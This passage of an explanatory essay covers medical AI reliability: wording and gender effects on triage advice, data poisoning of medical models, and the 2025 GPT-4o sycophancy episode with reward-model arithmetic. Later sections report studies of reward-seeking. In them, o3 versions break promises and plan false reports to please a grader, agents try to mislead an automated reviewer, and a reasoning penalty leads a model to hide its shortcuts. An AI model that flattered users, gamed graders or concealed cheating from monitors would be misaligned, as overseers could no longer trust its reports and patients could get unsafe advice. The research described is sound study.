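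Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, then advised each patient. The researchers recorded whether the advice was to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or referral. They also ran the original messages several times and subtracted the changes in advice that occurred between those runs. The table shows the remaining change in advice to manage at home, in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Patient wrongly switched to managing at home |
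|---|---|---|
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Anxious tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

After most of the rewrites, the models were more likely to wrongly stop recommending a clinician visit for women than for men. The researchers also removed all signs of gender and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. They found similar gaps between the patients each model guessed were women and those it guessed were men.

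One possible explanation is next-word training. Casual or emotional messages mostly appear on forums, where other members of the public reply, so a model may have learned to continue them with more casual advice. The experiment did not test this. Another possible explanation is that the models had little training on such messages. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test models on exam questions and then use them for very different tasks, which is a distribution shift. A second experiment, with simulated conversations, fits the idea that the models are fragile to many kinds of changes. Each of seven rewrites lowered diagnostic accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, and swapping a patient's gender lowered it about as much as adding typing errors.

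The method has a weakness because the same small language model made the changes of tone and gender and sorted the advice into categories. The researchers checked samples by hand, but a dramatic rewrite can make a symptom sound worse or bury it, and different advice would then be reasonable.

In their follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by asking doctors to judge the rewritten cases too. The researchers collected 7,356 judgements from ten doctors and about 226,000 answers from five models. On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the doctors' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual doctors did (90.5%). Rewriting the cases in a dramatic tone lowered GPT-4o's score by 10 points. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the doctors' majority view stayed the same after rewriting. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points,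 Qwen2.5 lost 13.0 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 14.2, while the doctors gained 0.8.

That last comparison overstates the doctors' consistency, because the selection removed the cases in which they had changed their minds. It is still good evidence against the models, because they responded to differences that most doctors considered irrelevant. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) likewise found that models were more sensitive than clinicians to gender and style. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical models lose accuracy when patients describe an illness in their own words.

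The two MIT studies seem to conflict. In the first, rewriting led models to withhold care, while in the second, the models recommended too much care and rewriting often made this worse. Both findings can be true because the first study's measures of withheld care counted only switches towards less care, and a model whose advice is unstable can also switch towards more. An average could then look acceptable while some patients stay at home with a serious illness and others have tests they don't need.

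All the models in these wording studies predate 2026, but a test of a newer product suggests similar problems. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to seek care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the tool's first independent safety evaluation, published in February. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but advised care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies.

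Race and gender had no significant effect, though Dataconomy notes that the study was not precise enough to rule out differences that would matter to patients. Playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7, which would raise a 10% chance to about 57%. People who habitually understate their pain may therefore face more danger from such a tool than people whose race it identifies.

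### The comparison with doctors

A model that treats patients unequally could still be fairer than the care they get now. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency departments in which women and men reported similar pain, but 60% of the women and 67% of the men received a painkiller, and 45% of the women and 56% of the men received an opioid. In another study, half of a sample of white medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people. Those who held these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower.

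These gaps are larger than most of those in the 2026 pain audit, but the two kinds of evidence are hard to compare. The emergency departments treated real patients, who differed in more than sex, while the models read short descriptions that were identical except for a few words. The fairest comparison gives doctors and models the same cases. *Sense and Sensitivity* did this, and the doctors' answers changed less than the models'. But those doctors were reading cases for a study, without patients waiting to be seen.

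A biased model used by many hospitals affects more patients than a biased doctor does. Patients who suspect that a doctor has treated them unfairly can ask another doctor, but a second opinion on a model's answer may come from the same model. However, a model is easier to test than a doctor, because researchers can give it the same case a thousand times.

### A small amount of false text

Some of the text that models learn from is false, by mistake or on purpose. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, measured the effect by training models on versions of The Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used. When medical misinformation replaced 0.001% of the words, the models became more likely to give harmful answers. Carew, a physician who summarised the study, puts the increase at about 5%, with a P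 value of 0.038. The effect is modest, with moderate statistical support, and was measured on a single collection. The experiment did not identify a level of misinformation low enough to be harmless, according to a report quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup*.

Such a small share can matter because the model's answer about a subject depends on the text about that subject. For example, if a collection of 10 million pages includes 1,000 about a particular drug, and 100 of those contain the same false claim, the false pages make up 0.001% of the collection but 10% of the pages about the drug. Scattered mistakes would partly cancel out, as random label noise does, but a repeated claim acts like label bias, and more text of the same kind doesn't correct it.

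The altered models scored as well as the unaltered ones on the public medical question sets that developers commonly use, which cover medicine broadly and would test few of the false claims. A good score is therefore weak evidence that any particular piece of advice is correct.

Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, but the reported F1 score of 85.7% implies that about one in five of the passages it flagged was not harmful. A database like this can show that a drug does not treat a disease, but it can't easily show whether waiting until Monday is safe for a particular patient. The database also needs regular updates as medicine changes.

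Training data can contain medical misinformation even without an attacker, because such misinformation is already widespread online and in existing training collections, as TechSpot notes. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from February 2026, reports that nine leading models could also repeat false claims placed in the hospital notes or social media posts they were asked to read. Cleaning the training data would not prevent this, because the false claims are in the prompt.

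### Languages with little text online

Web text is also unevenly spread across languages. About 93% of the words in GPT-3's training data were English. A language that supplies one word in 10,000 has almost no effect on the average loss. Knowledge can carry over from English, so a model that has learned the effects of insulin from English text need not relearn them in Swahili. Less carries over for facts found mainly in local sources, such as the names of medicines sold in a country or the diseases common there.

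In *Better to Ask in English*, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and a specialised medical model health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. Correct and consistent answers were more common in English. Those models are now old, and all four languages have hundreds of millions of speakers, so the results are weak evidence of how current models answer in languages with far less text online.

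Translating a question into English and the answer back avoids part of the problem but adds another source of error. Kulkarni and Visweswaran report that AI translation tools have made significant mistakes in clinical settings, which could affect safety. Translation also doesn't adapt the advice to local conditions, so a model trained mostly on American and European medicine may recommend a scan to someone who lives a day's journey from the nearest scanner.

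### Filtered and machine-written text

Developers remove duplicates and spam from the text they collect, and many use a classifier to keep the pages that look most useful. Penedo and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that models trained on pages rated as educational did better on tests of knowledge than models trained on a less selective collection. But filters have their own biases. Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the kind of filter used for GPT-3 and applied it to American school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Such a filter could remove misinformation but also much of the plain or informal writing that resembles patients' messages.

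Language models write a growing share of new web text. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models degrade if each generation learns from text written by the one before, an effect known as model collapse. Rare content disappears first. Suppose one text in 10,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model writes 10,000 texts to train the next model. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. If none does, no later generation can recover it.

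This describes a developer who throws away the original text, which few would do. Even in that study, keeping a tenth of the original data made the damage much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* with experiments that added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it, and the models did not collapse. They also showed that in a simple linear model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, reaching ten times the original after ten. If the data accumulate, the error still grows but never exceeds about 1.64 times the original.

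Accumulating data prevents collapse but does not correct false claims. In the antibiotics example, 20 documents in 100 contained the error. If a chatbot that always gives the most common answer writes 100 more, all will be right, and the share of false documents will fall to 10%. But if 60 of the original 100 had been wrong, the chatbot would repeat the error every time, and the share would rise to 80%.

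## A chatbot trained on users' approval

A model trained only to predict the next word continues text, so it may follow a patient's question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on people's judgements of its answers. These judgements are also training data, and they have their own gaps and errors. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to this stage of training, among other changes. The new version of ChatGPT flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

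### Turning choices into a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's training procedure. The model first learns from sample answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, reward signals rate the answers, and training makes higher-rated answers more likely.

People cannot rate every answer while training runs, so developers commonly train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two numbers into the chance that a rater picks A over B:

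P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The loss for each comparison is −log of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice.

Suppose a patient writes that they feel well and have stopped taking their blood pressure tablets. Answer A explains that high blood pressure rarely causes symptoms and advises calling the doctor. Answer B praises the patient for listening to their body. If 60 of 100 raters pick B, the average loss is smallest when the formula gives B a 60% chance of being preferred, which requires r_B − r_A = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The loss depends only on this difference, so the reward model learns which answer people liked more but not whether either was safe.

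The chatbot then trains against these numbers. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, and a setting β controls its strength. For the chatbot with the best total score,

odds of B over A after training = odds before × e^((r_B − r_A)/β)

If the two answers were equally likely at the start and β is 1, the chatbot gives answer B 60% of the time, the same share as among the raters. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the chatbot gives answer B, which praises the patient, 98% of the time. Training on a reward can therefore turn a modest majority into nearly uniform behaviour, whereas next-word training tends to reproduce the proportions in its data.

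### Gaps in the ratings

Accidental clicks do limited damage. If raters hit the wrong button 10% of the time, B's share falls from 60% to 58% and B still ranks first. If raters share a preference for answers that agree with them, the result is label bias. Collecting more ratings of the same kind measures that bias more precisely but doesn't remove it.

The reward model also combines the preferences of people who want different things. Suppose 80 of 100 raters are healthy, and 56 of them prefer a short, reassuring answer about chest pain. The other 20 have heart disease, and 18 of them prefer a longer answer that lists warning signs. The short answer wins by 58 to 42, so the reward model scores it higher for everyone unless the prompt reveals who is asking. This is the same problem as using one cut-off for two groups of patients.

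Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings add selective recording, because they come only from users who choose to click. They also tend to come early, so a patient can approve of an answer within seconds, long before finding out whether the advice was good.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

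According to OpenAI, the new version not only complimented users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the update as endorsing harmful statements. None of these accounts estimates how many people received such answers or acted on them.

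OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the answers had become overly supportive but disingenuous. The second, dated 2 May, said that the update combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

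The two accounts differ slightly on how new the signal was. The first describes learning from thumbs ratings as part of OpenAI's normal practice, while the second says the update introduced the extra reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the second to mean that the company had never used such a reward before. He said including thumbs-up data was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

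OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each signal, but an invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.3 on approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Each answer's total reward is a weighted average of its two scores.

| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.68 |
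| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The honest answer scores higher until approval has 40% of the weight. If two changes each raise approval's weight by 25 percentage points, the honest answer stays ahead after either change alone but falls behind after both. This fits OpenAI's remark that each change "had looked beneficial individually". But the company called its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

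### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests that could block the release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block it focused mostly on malicious users, although OpenAI also checked the model's answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health.

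The user trial could not independently check the update because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These reflect much the same kind of approval that the update had added to the reward, so a flattering model would score well on both the trial and the reward. Tests of chest X-ray classifiers had a similar weakness when the test labels contained the same errors as the training labels.

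Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company trusted its measurements over their impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help when people come to regret bad advice, but less when they never discover the advice was bad or remain happy with a chatbot that confirms a false belief. In its first account, OpenAI also promised users more control over the chatbot's personality, saying one default could not suit 500 million weekly users from every culture. More control addresses the problem of merging different users' tastes, but a user who wants flattery could then choose it.

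### How strongly ratings favour agreement

Well before the update, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five AI assistants were consistently sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, people were more likely to choose a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Training a model to score higher with a reward model sometimes made its answers less truthful.

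Later work suggests that the bias is smaller and less uniform than this might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of ratings, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. A reward model trained on such data may be correctly learning that people prefer agreement when they are right. The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found more social sycophancy in preferred answers across four datasets, though the differences were again small.

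A small difference in ratings can produce a larger difference in a chatbot's answers. With β at 0.1, a flattering answer that users prefer only 52% of the time has a 69% share after training. The size of this effect in practice depends on the other reward signals and on how long training runs.

The size of the effect also varied between the three collections. According to the paper, it can depend on factors including the subject, the user's openness and the instructions to raters. A developer who buys ratings from one group of people for one kind of conversation therefore can't assume that the resulting reward model reflects the preferences of patients in general.

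### Three statements about ethical concern

The claim that a system optimising a reward has no concern for ethics, which the GPT-4o episode may seem to support, combines three statements, and the evidence for each is different.

The objective of a reward model, like that of the cost score or the welfare check, includes a moral term only if someone adds one. Chatbot developers do add them. OpenAI says that when it chooses reward signals, it considers, among other things, whether answers are correct and safe and whether they follow its Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave. A moral term's influence depends on its weight relative to the other terms, and in April 2025 the others apparently outweighed it.

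A trained model can still represent moral norms and act on them. Optimisation does not prevent this, just as it does not prevent a classifier from learning what a tumour looks like. A model can learn about moral norms from text written by people, which contains a lot about promises, harm and fairness. If honest answers are rewarded more, training favours whatever inside the model produces them.

Whether the model follows those norms in unfamiliar cases is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between models and between stages of training. Experiments on behaviour can show whether a model still behaves well when good behaviour is no longer rewarded, but they do not settle whether it cares about anything in the way a person does.

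### The case for trained-in concern

Written principles are one source of moral terms. Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar purpose. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares pairs of answers against written principles, and its choices replace some of the human ratings used to train the reward model. Using these principles, the model can prefer the answer about blood pressure tablets that most raters disliked.

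An AI company's constitution describes how the company wants its model to behave, and is only indirect evidence of how the model does behave. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough" without strong tests.

Better evidence comes from measuring models before and after training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and social bias. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, saw the scores on three to five tests, and tried again. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted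 when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and most also appeared in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The rules barred the agents from copying answers from a stronger model. Nearly three quarters of the methods used the small model's own output, for example by training it on answers in which it did not give in to the user. Evidently the models could already behave better, and training made them do so more often. Variety also mattered, because methods tuned on a single test did not carry over to others.

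In an early trial on a much larger system, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. That version then scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. Meta used far more data for Llama 2-Chat, over 1.4 million human comparisons. But the unfinished Claude model had already had some training on relevant examples, so the 2,400 do not account for its whole score.

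These results count against the idea that optimisation rules out ethical behaviour. But Chen and colleagues studied only faults that already have tests, and did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also flagged 39 of their agents' 1,601 methods for cheating, a small example of optimisation leading to unethical behaviour. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about what it was doing.

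### When the grader and the developer disagree

A model may behave honestly because its training instilled honesty or because honesty gets high marks. Models of both kinds will act alike as long as honesty is rewarded, so training cannot distinguish them. Similarly, the loss for a COVID-19 classifier was the same whether a correct answer came from the lungs or from the lettering on the image. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a way to distinguish the two kinds of model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

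Researchers took several versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one long run of reinforcement learning, without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty; in the other's, the two are reversed. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what leadership demands, and never showed a model acting on either.

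The researchers then gave the copies a coding task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

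The late version usually followed the grader's preferences as described in the documents, against the leadership's stated wishes in both cases. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result. In one transcript, the model wrote in its reasoning that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but still planned to make the false promise because the grader would check only whether the code worked.

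The same late version broke its promise 9% of the time when honesty had the better marks in the documents. A developer who saw only those results would have called the model trustworthy.

Trivial choices of coding style showed the same trend. Across 14 tests, later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly when it conflicted with the preferences of users or leadership, or with an invented European law. Conflicts between any two of the other parties made little difference. Højmark and colleagues considered several explanations for the rise, including that later versions absorb the documents better, and concluded that none could account for it. On two of the four main coding tests, though, the evidence for a rise was mixed.

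The main reason for caution is that the result comes from a single training run, without the safety training a released model receives, and mostly from short programming tasks. It shows what reinforcement learning on tasks can do when nobody trains against the side effect. The researchers doubt that ordinary safety training would be enough, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader will score well in that too. The usual remedy for a shortcut is to add training cases in which it fails, for example by having every hospital supply both sick and healthy patients. Such cases are hard to build here because the grader decides what counts as success in every case.

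The researchers expect the tendency to grow with further reinforcement learning, because pleasing the grader scores well in many settings. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause.

### A penalty on open cheating

Adding a moral term can also change behaviour it was not meant to change. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts such as code that passes a test without solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to this written reasoning.

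Words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but features of the solutions that go with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number left unmentioned would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned openly would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

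In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, open mentions stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the lack of open mentions in the other run, though both runs were small. Cheng (2026), who quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so the size of the effect may differ in other companies' models.

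The penalty's designers wanted less cheating, but the training reward also depended on whether the model's reasoning looked innocent, so the model could increase its reward by leaving things out of that reasoning.

How often models cheat can change quickly from one release to the next. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation in which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) described a report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

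A low rate is good for users whatever its cause, but it is weaker evidence about cases that nobody grades. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences openly in a prompt, some models recognised the setup as a test. One reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.
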